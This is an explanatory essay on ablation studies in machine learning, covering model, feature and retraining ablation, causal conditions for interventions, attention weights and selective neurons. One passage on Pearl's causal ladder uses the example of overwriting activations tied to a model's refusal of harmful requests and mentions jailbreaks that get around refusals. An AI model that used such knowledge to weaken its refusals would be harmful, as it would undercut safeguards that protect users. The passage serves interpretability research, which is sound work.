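# Ablation studies in machine learning: removing parts and inputs as causal experiments, and what the results can show

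## What is removed in an ablation study, and where the method came from

An ablation study is an experiment in which researchers remove or disable one part of a machine-learning system and measure how the system's behaviour changes. The part may be a component inside a trained neural network, a piece of the input, or an element of the network's training. Both the word and the reasoning come from medicine, where ablation means the removal of tissue. If a capacity suffers when a part is removed, the part presumably contributed to that capacity. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, call ablation the simplest kind of intervention on a neural network, artificial or biological. Li and Janson (2024) write in *Optimal Ablation for Interpretability* that researchers usually assess a component's importance to a task by disabling it and measuring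 the impact.

### Three kinds of ablation

*Model ablation* disables a component of a trained network and leaves the rest unchanged, including the learned weights. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) disabled, one at a time, the MLP blocks in GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. MLP blocks are one of the two main kinds of component in such a model. The model still did well on a simple sentence-completion task unless the disabled block was the one in the first layer. This kind of experiment tests how much the trained network's current behaviour depends on a component.

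*Feature ablation* removes part of a trained model's input, such as a column of a table, a word or a patch of an image, without changing the network, to find which parts of the input the output depends on. An image classifier may label photographs correctly because it detects the object, or because it detects a background that often appears with that object. *An Overview of Computational Approaches for Interpretation Analysis* (2018) describes a study in which researchers masked the foreground to check that their classifier was not relying on the background. If the labels had stayed correct with the object hidden, the classifier must have been using the background.

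In *ablation with retraining*, researchers remove a component, a feature or a training ingredient, then retrain the model without it. Sheikholeslami, Ghasemirahni and colleagues (2025), in *Utilizing Large Language Models for Ablation Studies*, give an example with a public dataset of 250,000 particle collisions, each described by 30 columns of measurements. Their design deletes six of the columns, one or two at a time, and trains a new classifier of the same type on each reduced table. The new classifier can make up for a missing column by using others that correlate with it. Its score therefore shows how well a classifier can be trained without the column, not how much the original classifier used it. Sheikholeslami and colleagues call this procedure "feature ablation" too, so readers can't tell from the name alone whether the model was retrained.

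Removing a part before training can lead to the opposite conclusion from damaging it afterward. DETR is a transformer network that finds and labels objects in photographs. Its developers removed all the blocks of its encoder, the half that processes the image, before training, and lost only 3.9 percentage points of average precision. In *Detection Transformers Under the Knife*, Hütten, Hölken and colleagues (2025) relied partly on that result to predict that the encoder's attention layers would be the least sensitive of the parts they planned to damage in the finished network, but those layers were the most sensitive. Setting a random half of the relevant weights to zero lowered a score for the placement of boxes around objects by 39 points, from a baseline of about 70. The sizes of the two drops aren't directly comparable, because the studies used different measures and did not remove quite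 the same thing. But the direction makes sense, because a network trained without an encoder can learn another way to do the job, while one trained with an encoder has no chance to adapt when half of its encoder's attention weights are set to zero.

### The parts of a transformer

GPT-2 Small is a transformer, the architecture of nearly all recent language models. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers). This vector is the starting state of the *residual stream* at that token's position. Twelve layers then act on the stream in turn.

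Each layer has twelve *attention heads* and one *multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block*. The heads move information between positions. For each position, a head computes weights for the tokens up to that point and outputs a weighted mixture of information from those tokens. The MLP block processes each position separately. Researchers commonly label a head by its layer and number, both counted from zero, so head 9.6 is the seventh head in the tenth layer. A component's *activation* is its output for a given input.

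Components communicate by addition. If *x* is the state of the stream as it enters an attention layer, and *h*₁(*x*) to *h*₁₂(*x*) are the outputs of the twelve heads, the stream leaves the layer as

*x* + *h*₁(*x*) + *h*₂(*x*) + … + *h*₁₂(*x*).

The MLP block takes this sum as input and adds its own vector to it. To ablate a head, an experimenter replaces its term in the sum with something else, most simply a vector of zeros. The sum keeps its size, so the rest of the network still runs, and the later components compute their outputs from the altered stream. Removing a part can break other architectures. When Sheikholeslami and colleagues removed a layer from a small image network, the program crashed because the next layer expected inputs of a different size. They had to change that layer too, so the two networks they compared differed in slightly more than the missing layer.

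After the last layer, the model rescales the stream at the final position and multiplies it by a matrix to get a score, called a *logit*, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities for the next token. The ratio between two tokens' probabilities is *e* raised to the difference between their logits. A *logit difference* of 0 means the two tokens are equally probable, and a difference of 3 means one is about twenty times as probable as the other.

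### Indirect object identification

Much of the research on ablation in language models uses the same task, *indirect object identification*, which Wang and colleagues introduced. The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and has to predict the next word. The correct answer is "Mary", the indirect object, not "John", the subject. A model can solve the task by outputting the name that has appeared only once. Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

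They scored the model by the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. Over 100,000 sentences, this difference averaged 3.56 for GPT-2 Small, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. The average probability of the correct name was only 49%, because these sentences can also continue with words such as "the" or "her". The logit difference ignores these other continuations, so it measures the choice between the two names well but is a poor measure of anything else a removal may have disturbed.

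*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) puts the same model's accuracy at roughly 80%, presumably under a stricter standard, such as requiring the correct name to come first among all tokens. It also explains that the task is appealing because the answer is a single token and easy to score, the sentences vary along controlled dimensions, the model gets some of them wrong, and there is an existing literature for comparison, beginning with the circuit of 26 attention heads that Wang and colleagues proposed. The task has also become a test for automated researchers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes this circuit by referring to the published work and credits it to Anthropic, although Wang and colleagues were at Redwood Research and the University of California, Berkeley. The task is easy and the model is tiny by current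 standards, so ablation findings from this setup may not hold for larger models.

### The ablation effect

An ablation study reports the *ablation effect*, which is the ablated model's performance minus the intact model's, on the same inputs and by the same measure.

Suppose the intact model, run on the sentence about Mary and John, gives "Mary" a logit of 14.2 and "John" a logit of 10.6. The logit difference is 3.6, which makes "Mary" about 37 times as probable as "John". An experimenter then sets the output of one attention head to zero and runs the sentence again. The logits are now 13.0 and 10.9, so the difference is 2.1 and "Mary" is only about 8 times as probable as "John". The ablation effect is the change in the logit difference, 2.1 − 3.6 = −1.5.

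If the experimenter had instead counted how often the correct name gets the higher logit, the effect on this sentence would be zero, because "Mary" has the higher logit both before and after the removal. An ablation effect therefore depends on the measure and the inputs as well as on the component removed. Averaging can also hide effects. If removing a head lowers the logit difference by 1.5 on half the sentences and raises it by 1.5 on the other half, the average effect is zero, even though the removal changes the logit difference on every sentence.

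A negative effect means harm as long as higher scores are better. The sign flips for a measure such as prediction error, where lower is better, and in the many papers that report the drop as a positive number. Removal sometimes improves a score. Hütten and colleagues zeroed 30% of the weights in one block's cross-attention layer at a time in DETR's decoder, the half of the network that produces the boxes and labels. Classification improved by up to 1.3 points, whichever block they chose, but the placement of the boxes mostly got worse, so it would be rash to conclude that the network was better off without those weights.

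### From brain lesions to ablation tables

The French physiologist M. J. P. Flourens introduced the method in the early nineteenth century. He removed parts of pigeons' brains and worked out roughly what the cerebellum and several other regions do, as Molinari (2020) recounts in *Designing a Performant Ablation Study Framework for PyTorch*. Flourens looked at the general effects of the damage. In 1902 the American psychologist Shepherd Ivory Franz published a more specific test, which W. W. Norton's *Memory and the Equipotentiality Debate* describes. Franz trained cats to escape from a puzzle box, then removed parts of the cortex and observed the effect on that one learned response. This is close to the design of a model ablation, in which the task is fixed and the model has finished learning it. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) also compares lesions to model ablations. When a lesion produces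 a deficit, neuroscientists assume that the damaged region takes part in the behaviour, though they dispute how far such inferences can go.

Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, brought the term to computing in a 1975 tutorial on speech-understanding systems. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) credits him with naming the technique by analogy with studies in biology. The speech programs of the time combined separate modules of knowledge about, for instance, sounds, vocabulary and grammar. Hütten and colleagues report the argument that even people who had engineered every part of such a system often did not know what each part contributed, and that removing parts was a practical way to find out.

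Newell required that the system degrade gracefully, meaning that it keeps working, if less well, when a part is missing. If a program halts whenever any one of its modules is absent, every module shows the same total loss, and experimenters cannot tell a major contribution from a minor one. With such brittle programs, they could replace a part instead of removing it, for example by substituting exhaustive search for a clever search strategy.

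Neural networks meet this condition so well that the results of ablating them can be hard to interpret. Millière and Buckner recount that in the 1980s, connectionist researchers built small networks as models of the mind and disabled some of their units at random. Performance declined gradually, much as it does in damaged brains. The usual explanation is that such a network spreads each piece of information over many units. Removing any single unit may then have little effect, which could mean either that the unit does nothing important or that other units carry the same information. Newell's engineers knew what each module was for, but nobody assigns a function to a unit in a trained network, so the experimenter has to discover what the unit does as well as how much it matters.

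Researchers who built learning programs also took up the method. Langley (1988), in the editorial *Machine learning as an experimental science*, recommended running a system with and without a given component and measuring the difference. Researchers could then safely remove a component that did not help learning. In language processing before deep learning, researchers commonly removed whole sets of input features to see which information their systems used. With deep learning, ablation tables became a familiar part of papers that propose a new architecture. Each row gives the score of a version that lacks one component, usually trained separately. Many papers still omit the table, as Sheikholeslami and colleagues observe, partly because each row requires another training run and another version of the code.

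People now use the term "ablation" more loosely. Hütten and colleagues find it applied to experiments that tune settings or swap one module for another, often to justify a design after the fact. *Ablation of a Robot's Brain* (2018) objects that such work resembles a parameter search more than a biological ablation. It returned to the older idea by damaging a trained network that controlled a robot. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) applied the same approach to two image classifiers, reasoning that neuroscience had decades of experience with large neural systems that nobody had designed. In both classifiers, some parts mattered far more than others. Some of these influential parts contributed to the task as a whole, while others helped recognize particular classes of image.

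## When a removal counts as a causal intervention

A researcher who concludes from an ablation effect that the removed part contributed to the behaviour must assume that the removal changed that part and disturbed nothing else that matters. Philosophers and statisticians have worked out what this assumption involves, mostly with medicine and the social sciences in mind.

### Woodward's conditions and Pearl's do-operator

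On the interventionist account of causation, which the philosopher James Woodward set out in *Making Things Happen* (2003), *X* causes *Y* if some way of changing *X* would change *Y*. Not every way of changing *X* will do. Woodward gave four conditions that a manipulation *I* must meet to count as an intervention on *X* with respect to *Y*. Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, quotes them in full. Slightly simplified, they are:

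1. *I* causes *X*.
2. *I* acts as a switch. At some values of *I*, *X* depends only on *I* and no longer on its other causes.
3. *I* affects *Y* only through *X*.
4. *I* is statistically independent of anything that causes *Y* by a route that bypasses *X*.

In a drug trial, *I* is the coin toss that assigns patients to treatment, *X* is taking the drug and *Y* is recovery. The toss does not cause *X* if no patient takes the drug. It does not act as a switch for *X* if patients in the control group buy the drug elsewhere. It affects *Y* other than through *X* if treated patients also get more attention from nurses. If doctors ignore the toss and give the drug to their healthier patients, the assignment is no longer independent of other causes of recovery. A trial can meet all these conditions when the drug works by lowering blood pressure, because the change in blood pressure is an effect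 of *X*.

Millière and Buckner give a stricter test for a *direct* cause, in which an intervention on *X* must change *Y* while every other variable stays fixed. Ablation experiments usually let later components respond to the removal, so they measure a part's total effect, including the effects of any changes in those components.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave the same idea a notation. *P*(*Y* | *X* = *x*) is the distribution of *Y* among the cases where *X* happens to equal *x*, while *P*(*Y* | do(*X* = *x*)) is the distribution of *Y* when someone sets *X* to *x*. In a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, the do-operator deletes every arrow into *X* and keeps the others.

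A toy network shows the difference between observing a component and intervening on it. Let *Z* be a quantity in the residual stream that equals 1 on half the sentences and 0 on the rest. One attention head copies it, so the head's output *H* always equals *Z*. Later layers read both, and the logit difference is *Y* = 3*Z* + *H*. In the intact network, *Y* = 4 whenever *H* = 1 and *Y* = 0 whenever *H* = 0, a gap of 4. If an experimenter sets *H* instead, *Z* stays as it was. The average of *Y* is then 2.5 under do(*H* = 1) and 1.5 under do(*H* = 0), a gap of 1, which is the head's own contribution. The effect of ablating the head by setting it to zero is smaller in size. The intact average of *Y* is 2, so the effect is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. It is only half the gap because the head was already outputting zero on half the sentences.

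### Fixing a variable and shifting it

Setting *H* to 0 fixes its value, whereas adding 2 to *H* only shifts it, so the head outputs 3 on some sentences and 2 on others, and its output still depends on *Z*. Statisticians often call the first kind of intervention hard and the second soft. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the same distinction for language models. They write do(*v* = *v*′) for operations that set a target to a definite value, such as zeroing an activation or *patching* it (replacing it with one recorded on another input). They use a more general notation for scaling, fine-tuning and *steering* (adding a vector to the activations to push the model's behaviour in some direction).

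A shift can still show that *H* affects *Y*, as when adding 2 to *H* changes *Y*. But a shift does not meet Woodward's switch condition, and it can't show how the model behaves when the head's output carries no information about the sentence.

The same operation can fix one variable and shift another. Hütten and colleagues zeroed half of the attention weights in DETR's encoder. This fixed those weights but shifted the activations, because the layers' outputs still varied with the image. The drop they measured is therefore the effect of damaging the encoder's attention, and removing all of its contribution might have had a different effect.

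### Overwriting an activation

Suppose *X* is the output of head 9.6 in GPT-2 Small, *Y* is the logit difference on the sentences about Mary and John, and *I* is a line of code that replaces the head's output with zeros. Suppose also that the experimenter runs every sentence once with this line and once without it. The removal then meets all four conditions almost trivially. First, the code changes the head's output, unless that output was already zero. Second, the new output doesn't depend on the sentence. Third, the code changes no other number directly, so any effect on the logits has to pass through the head's term in the residual stream. Fourth, the removal can't be correlated with the difficulty of the sentences, because each one is run both ways.

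Brain lesions rarely meet the conditions for a causal intervention so well. A scalpel can cut fibres that only pass through the region of interest, so the lesion can affect behaviour by a route other than that region. Many human lesions come from strokes, which tend to occur in people whose blood vessels are already unhealthy, so the damage is not independent of other causes of poor performance.

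Ablations in software can also fail these conditions, usually because the removal forces another change. For example, Sheikholeslami and colleagues had to alter a second layer, and that alteration could affect the score by itself. The independence condition fails if a researcher compares the ablated model's score on one set of sentences with the intact model's published score on another.

Buijsman finds that changes to inputs and training data can also meet the conditions for an intervention, if "causes" is replaced with a weaker notion of dependence. A change to the input affects the output only through the function the model computes, and a change to the data affects the learned function only through the training procedure. Feature ablation can therefore be a proper intervention on a finished model's input, and ablation with retraining can be one on the training procedure or its data.

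### When the variable is what an activation carries

Researchers usually want to know what a head's output represents, such as grammatical number, rather than the values themselves. In "The keys to the cabinet", the subject is plural, so the next word should be "are", not "is". Suppose a *probe*, a small classifier that takes the head's activations as input, can tell plural subjects from singular ones.

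The probe's success does not show that the model uses this information. Millière and Buckner compare probing to working out a word from the ripples made by throwing block letters into a pond. An observer with the right equipment might manage it, but the pond does nothing with the word. Joshi and colleagues cite evidence that a probe's accuracy does not correlate with how much the model's task depends on the property. The next step is to ablate the head. If the score for "are" falls, has the experimenter intervened on grammatical number?

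In an invented example, a head's activation has two coordinates, *n* and *k*. *n* is +1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one. *k* is 1 when the noun is "keys", a word that favours "are" for some reason unrelated to number, such as common phrases in the training text. The logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" equals 2*n* + *k*.

| Operation | Activation (*n*, *k*) | Logit difference | Ablation effect |
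|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | 3 | – |
| Zero the whole activation | (0, 0) | 0 | −3 |
| Zero only *n* | (0, 1) | 1 | −2 |
| Set *n* to singular | (−1, 1) | −1 | −4 |

A paper could describe any of the last three operations as removing the information that the subject is plural. But zeroing the whole activation also changes *k*, which affects the score independently of grammatical number. Philosophers call such a manipulation *fat-handed* because it changes other causes of the outcome along with its target. Zeroing the activation therefore fails Woodward's third condition as an intervention on number, although it meets that condition as an intervention on the activation.

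Zeroing *n* and setting *n* to singular both leave *k* unchanged, yet one effect is twice the size of the other. "Not plural" can mean either singular or no number at all, so making *n* "not plural" is an *ambiguous manipulation*. The standard example in the literature on causal inference is total cholesterol, which includes both LDL cholesterol, which promotes heart disease, and HDL cholesterol, which does not. A treatment that lowers a patient's total from 220 to 200 may have lowered either one. Two correctly run trials could therefore lower the total by the same amount with different diets and report different effects on the heart. The effect of lowering total cholesterol has no single value unless we specify how the total is lowered. Similarly, two laboratories that both remove grammatical number from a model can get different results because they performed different operations.

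The other conditions are also harder to meet. If a second head also carries the subject's number, ablating the first does not switch the variable off, because what the model carries about number still depends on the sentence. Patching can break independence if, for example, the replacement activation comes from a sentence with a singular subject and the singular sentences in the collection tend to be shorter. The patch then also introduces a difference in length. Joshi and colleagues warn that patching and steering also change how the rest of the network processes the variable. The measured effect may then reflect where the patch came from or how strongly the experimenter applied it.

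Real activations also do not come with coordinates labelled *n* and *k*. An analysis may find a two-dimensional subspace that predicts the behaviour, but as Joshi and colleagues point out, the prediction is equally good whichever pair of axes a researcher draws inside it. Identifying the axis for number requires further constraints, or sentences in which number changes while other properties stay the same. They compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetized, that look and weigh the same and can be told apart only with a magnet. If number and topic always change together in the data, an experimenter cannot separate their effects. Theories of causal abstraction try to state exactly when a variable such as number corresponds to a set of activations.

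### Attention weights

Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020), in *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, argue that experimenters cannot intervene cleanly even on some of a network's own numbers, such as attention weights, which determine how much information from each token goes into an attention layer's output. Many researchers had displayed these weights as heat maps over a text and treated the brightest words as the reasons for a classifier's decision.

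Two studies from 2019 tested whether attention weights show what a model relies on. Jain and Wallace scrambled the attention weights of trained text classifiers and found that performance sometimes did not suffer. They also found weights very different from the originals that left the output unchanged. Serrano and Smith set attention weights to zero, in some cases more than 90% of them, and the classifiers' decisions often stayed the same. Both teams concluded that attention weights are a poor guide.

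Grimsley and colleagues agree that the weights do not explain the decisions, but for a different reason. They classify both studies as attempted interventions in Woodward's sense, then argue that the attempts fail. A *surgical* intervention has to hold the other relevant variables constant, but an attention layer is only the last stage of a larger system and gets its input from earlier layers. In their diagram, *D* affects *H* only through other variables. Changing *D* cannot change *H* while those variables are held fixed, so Grimsley and colleagues conclude that a surgical intervention is impossible there, and that attention weights cannot supply causal explanations at all.

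This demands more than Woodward's conditions do. His third condition makes an exception for variables that lie between *X* and *Y*, so *D* can be an indirect cause of *H*. The earlier layers do not vary either, because the program computes them before the attention weights, and overwriting the weights does not change them. If the output then stays the same, the experimenter has learned that this change to the weights had no causal effect on the output for these inputs.

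The way attention works gives their conclusion better support. An experimenter cannot change one weight and leave everything else normal, because the weights for a given position sum to one. Setting one to zero means either raising the others or letting the total fall below one, which did not happen in training. Each weight also multiplies a vector into which earlier layers may already have mixed information from neighbouring words. Zeroing the weight on the word "terrible" does not remove "terrible" from the computation. The heat maps were supposed to show the importance of words, but a weight represents that only roughly, so manipulating it has the same problem as manipulating grammatical number.

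Wiegreffe and Pinter answered the first study with experiments in 2019. Some of the tasks were so easy that classifiers did just as well with equal weights on every word. On the others, they trained the attention layer together with the rest of the model and found much less room for alternative weights that gave the same output. Grimsley and colleagues read this as support for their view that attention cannot be separated from the rest of the model. But, as with DETR, what a newly trained model can do is a separate question from what the finished model depends on.

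### Three rungs of causal claims

Even a clean intervention supports only some kinds of claims. Pearl sorts causal questions into three rungs of a ladder: association, intervention and counterfactual. Joshi and colleagues apply the ladder to a language model's refusal of harmful requests.

On the rung of association, a researcher finds that certain activations in a layer predict whether the model will refuse, which shows that refusal can be decoded from that layer. On the rung of intervention, the researcher overwrites those activations and the refusal rate changes. This shows that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions tested, but not that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). On the counterfactual rung, the researcher asks whether the model would have refused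 a particular prompt that did jailbreak it if its activations had been different. Evidence from one rung does not by itself justify a claim on a higher one.

Joshi and colleagues put ablation on the rung of intervention. If ablating head 9.6 lowers the average logit difference, the result shows that the head contributes to the behaviour on these sentences, given this replacement value. They put the claim that a component is *necessary* on the counterfactual rung, because it means that the output for a specific input would have been different without the component. An average effect cannot establish this for every input. If an ablation cuts a model's accuracy on 100 sentences from 99% to 60%, the component was necessary for a correct answer on at least 39 sentences, but the model still got 60 right without it.

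If a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", we can ask what it would have output had its layer 5 activation been the one it has for "The Colosseum is in". Pearl's method for answering such counterfactual questions has three steps: infer the background conditions behind the original run, change the activation, and work out the consequences with those conditions held fixed. Joshi and colleagues say that ordinary patching carries out only the second step, and that the other two require a structural model of how the variables depend on one another.

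This requirement is easier to meet for a trained network than for a patient, because an experimenter can run the same sentence twice. A patient cannot both take a drug and not take it. The background conditions are the input, the weights and, if the model samples its output at random, the random seed, and the experimenter can record all of them. The program itself is the structural model. The experimenter can therefore compute a counterfactual about an activation on a given sentence, provided that they keep the per-sentence results and not just the average. Joshi and colleagues say it is an open question when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide in transformers. Counterfactuals about concepts are harder to compute, because testing "The model would have said 'is' if it had taken the subject to be singular" requires a way to change only what the model takes the subject to be.

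Joshi and colleagues collected 186 claims from 50 papers on the internal workings of models and compared the rung of each claim's wording with the rung of the method behind it. The wording was on a higher rung in 53.5% of the claims they could score. Most of these were one rung too high, and 12.4% of all scored claims were two rungs too high. Overstatement was about as common in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space does not explain it. One recurring pattern in their coding guide is reporting an ablation result as proof that a component is "necessary".

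The figure measures how claims are worded, and it depends on the coding rules. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, made the original annotations, and seven language models that repeated the scoring agreed only moderately with one another. The rules counted words such as "encodes" and phrases such as "the circuit" as counterfactual claims, even though many researchers use them loosely. They also ignored hedges, so "may encode" counted the same as "encodes". When Joshi and colleagues reclassified the claims that rested only on such conventions, the share fell to 47.0%. The distinction between the rungs is also less clear than the scoring implies. The guide places "ablation" on the rung of intervention and "necessity tests" on the counterfactual rung, though an ablation is the usual way to test necessity.

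### Models as mathematical objects

Buijsman objects to all causal language about machine-learning models. He argues that a trained model is a mathematical function, and that mathematical objects do not cause anything. Other philosophers had described the steps by which a network processes a mammogram as causal processes. Buijsman accepts that causal processes occur on the chip that runs the program, but he distinguishes the chip from the model. Software is an abstract specification that many machines can carry out, and it stays the same even if a chip malfunctions and prints the wrong answer. He thinks that people who ask why a model gave a certain output are asking about the specification.

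On this view, even describing an ablation is awkward, because the output of head 9.6 for a given input follows from the weights by arithmetic. Asking what would have happened if it had been zero is like asking what would follow if 2 + 2 were 5. Buijsman borrows a solution from philosophers of mathematics, who allow such questions and answer them by considering the *impossible* world that differs least from the actual one. He adds that, for a model, the easiest way to find the answer is to run the altered program.

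Buijsman then has to explain why causes explain their effects and not the reverse, since equations can be read both ways. Some algorithms start from a desired output and calculate the smallest change to the input that would produce it, so the output seems to determine the input as much as the input determines the output. Buijsman attributes the asymmetry to the order of execution. A program has to compute earlier values before later ones, and changing the output by hand while the program runs does not change the input.

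That answer leaves experimenters with most of what they need. The order of execution is a fact about machines running programs, and Buijsman allows that the asymmetry may rest on causation in those machines. He also accepts Woodward's conditions, with "causes" replaced by "makes a difference to". An ablation is also an event in which someone changes a line of code, a computer runs it, and different numbers come out. One can describe that event as cause and effect without taking a position on whether the abstract function has causes.

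His view does matter for questions that no removal can answer, such as why a classifier that is fair to two groups by one definition is unfair by another. Three common definitions of fairness require the groups to have, respectively, equal rates of positive predictions, equal true positive rates, and equal true negative rates. A theorem shows that no classifier can meet all three, except in special cases such as when the trait is equally common in both groups. The theorem is the explanation, and ablating the classifier's components one by one would never reveal it. Grimsley and colleagues also recommend mathematical explanations of this kind as an alternative to explanations that merely sound causal, which they call "causal fake news".

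### Intervention and observation

Mikhalevich, in *Intervention and Experiment*, accepts that interventions reveal causes but denies that they give better evidence than observation just because they are interventions. Her main example is John Snow's study of cholera in nineteenth-century London. Snow found that cases followed the supply of contaminated water. Which households got that water had little to do with class or other likely causes of disease, so residents were in effect already divided into a treatment group and a control group. Mikhalevich argues that Snow would have learned nothing more about the cause by sending the contaminated water to randomly chosen houses himself.

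In her second example, Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth had watched a baboon troop in Botswana for years and believed that the animals kept track of one another's social rank. To test this, they spliced recordings so that a high-ranking baboon seemed to submit to a low-ranking one. Bystanders looked towards the loudspeaker for longer than they did when the calls fitted the hierarchy. Mikhalevich says the evidence would have had the same logical structure if the researchers had observed enough real reversals, but using recordings saved time. In her view, intervention is convenient and gives access to conditions that might never arise naturally, but the strength of the evidence comes from *control*, which means isolating the thing under study from other possible causes.

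The philosopher Samir Okasha defends the opposite view. He argues that an experimenter who makes something *F* and then checks whether it is *G* has put the rule "all *F*s are *G*" at risk, whereas an observer who comes across a thing that is both *F* and *G* has not. Mikhalevich replies that an observer can also find an *F* first and check for *G* afterwards, so whether the rule is at risk depends on the order in which the researcher learns the two facts, not on who or what produced the *F*.

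Her argument is a useful warning about ablation. Zeroing a whole attention head to study grammatical number is a poorly controlled intervention. Comparing existing sentences that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural may give better evidence about number, even though the researcher removes nothing.

But the access that Mikhalevich treats as a practical benefit is often necessary inside a network. Snow could compare households that were alike in most ways but drank different water. A head, however, computes its output from the residual stream, and later components can read the same stream directly, so there may be no cases in which the head's output varies while everything else stays the same. In the toy network, *H* equals *Z* on every sentence. A network that computes 3*Z* + *H* therefore behaves exactly like one that computes 4*Z* and ignores the head, and observing more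 sentences cannot distinguish them. Setting *H* to zero once, while *Z* is 1, can distinguish them, because the first network then gives 3 and the second gives 4.

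## Choosing the part of the network to remove

Before removing part of a network, an experimenter has to decide what counts as a part. The weights do not determine this, because the same computation can be divided in many ways. The choice affects both the size of the ablation effect and what it means.

The largest unit commonly removed from a transformer is a layer. Removing a layer means leaving out everything its attention heads and MLP block would have added to the residual stream, so the stream reaches the next layer unchanged. Smaller units include individual heads and MLP blocks, and the *neurons* within an MLP block are smaller still. An MLP block multiplies its input by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to get its output. Each number in the longer list, after the nonlinear function, is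 one neuron's activation.

Besides units of the architecture, an experimenter can remove a *direction*, which is a weighted combination of the numbers in an activation, such as equal parts of neuron 7 and neuron 90. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns a large set of directions from the first network's activations. Researchers call these directions *features*, though they are inside the network, unlike the input features removed in feature ablation.

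Google's small language model Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) count a total of 234 heads and MLP blocks in the model, and 239,616 MLP neurons. They also use published sparse autoencoders that describe its activations with 425,984 features. The model's activation space has infinitely many directions.

### Attention heads

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, multiplied each attention head's output by a switch that was normally 1, and set the switch to 0 to remove the head. In one of their models, a transformer that translates English into French, only eight of the encoder's 96 self-attention heads made a statistically significant difference when removed, and for four of those eight, removal improved the translations.

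They then removed all the heads in a layer except the best one. In BERT, a language model that Google trained to fill in hidden words, doing this to any one layer did not significantly lower the score on a test of reasoning about sentence pairs. The translation model also did well with one head in most layers. The exception was the last layer connecting the encoder to the decoder. Leaving it with one head lowered the BLEU score, a measure of overlap with human translations, by 13.56 points from 36.05.

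Many heads are dispensable only while enough of the others remain, so these results do not show that most heads do nothing. When Michel and colleagues removed heads from all over the model, starting with those they estimated to be least important, they could take out about 20% of the heads in the translation model and 40% in BERT without noticeable harm. Removing more made performance drop sharply.

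Some attention heads become more important than others during training. In a smaller translation model, Michel and colleagues found that most heads were about equally important in the first two passes through the data. From the tenth pass on, they could remove up to 40% of the heads and keep 85–90% of the original score.

### Selective neurons

Researchers had long been interested in single neurons that respond to recognizable things, such as one class of image. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether these neurons matter most to a classifier. They measured a neuron's *class selectivity* as

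(*μ*max − *μ*rest) / (*μ*max + *μ*rest),

where *μ*max is its average activation on the class that activates it most and *μ*rest is its average on all the other classes. A neuron that averages 3 on pictures of dogs and 1 on everything else scores (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. A neuron that is active for only one class scores 1.

Morcos and colleagues then set one unit at a time to zero in several image classifiers. In the convolutional networks, a unit was a whole feature map, the grid of outputs that one filter produces across an image. In a small network that recognized handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity had almost no correlation (0.095) with the damage from removing it. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Morcos and colleagues concluded that networks may not need highly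 selective units to perform well.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy was the wrong measure. They worked partly with AlexNet, an early convolutional network, trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of place. Removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. A loss of that size in one of 365 classes lowers the overall average by only about 0.14 points.

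Selectivity did predict how much removing a unit would hurt its worst-affected class. Picking the worst of 365 classes exaggerates the damage somewhat, because some class will do badly by chance. But chance would not explain why removing the waterfall unit mainly hurt the waterfall, fountain and hot spring classes. The two teams' measurements agree, as Zhou and colleagues note, because a selective unit can be unimportant on average but very important to a few classes.

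The small average effects also have a simpler explanation. A unit that is active for only one class already outputs about zero on most images, so setting it to zero changes little. *Much Easier Said Than Done* reports results that fit this explanation. In its experiments on groups of units in four image networks, selectivity combined with average activity predicted the damage better than selectivity alone.

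None of these removals show whether a network needed to develop selective units. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) tested that in *Selectivity considered harmful* by penalizing selectivity during training. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), the results show that networks do not need to learn class selectivity and that it sometimes makes them worse. Selectivity may still matter early in training, since *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found it important for learning in the first passes through the data.

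### Polysemanticity and superposition

Some neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. If a neuron responds to both dates and French text, ablating it damages the network's processing of both, and the measured effect depends on how many test sentences contain dates or French. The neuron could look useless if the test set contains neither.

A leading explanation is *superposition*, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) showed this in small networks that had to compress five features into two numbers and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually present, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five and arranged their directions as a pentagon. Overlap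 causes errors when several features are active together, but this rarely happens if each one is rare.

Because the features in the pentagon overlap, setting either coordinate to zero affects more than one of them. If feature 1 is at (1, 0), features 2 and 5 are at about (0.31, ±0.95), and features 3 and 4 are at about (−0.81, ±0.59). Setting the first coordinate to zero, as if ablating a neuron, erases feature 1 completely, but also removes about 65% of the squared length of features 3 and 4 and about 10% of that of features 2 and 5. Setting the second coordinate to zero leaves feature 1 intact and damages the other four.

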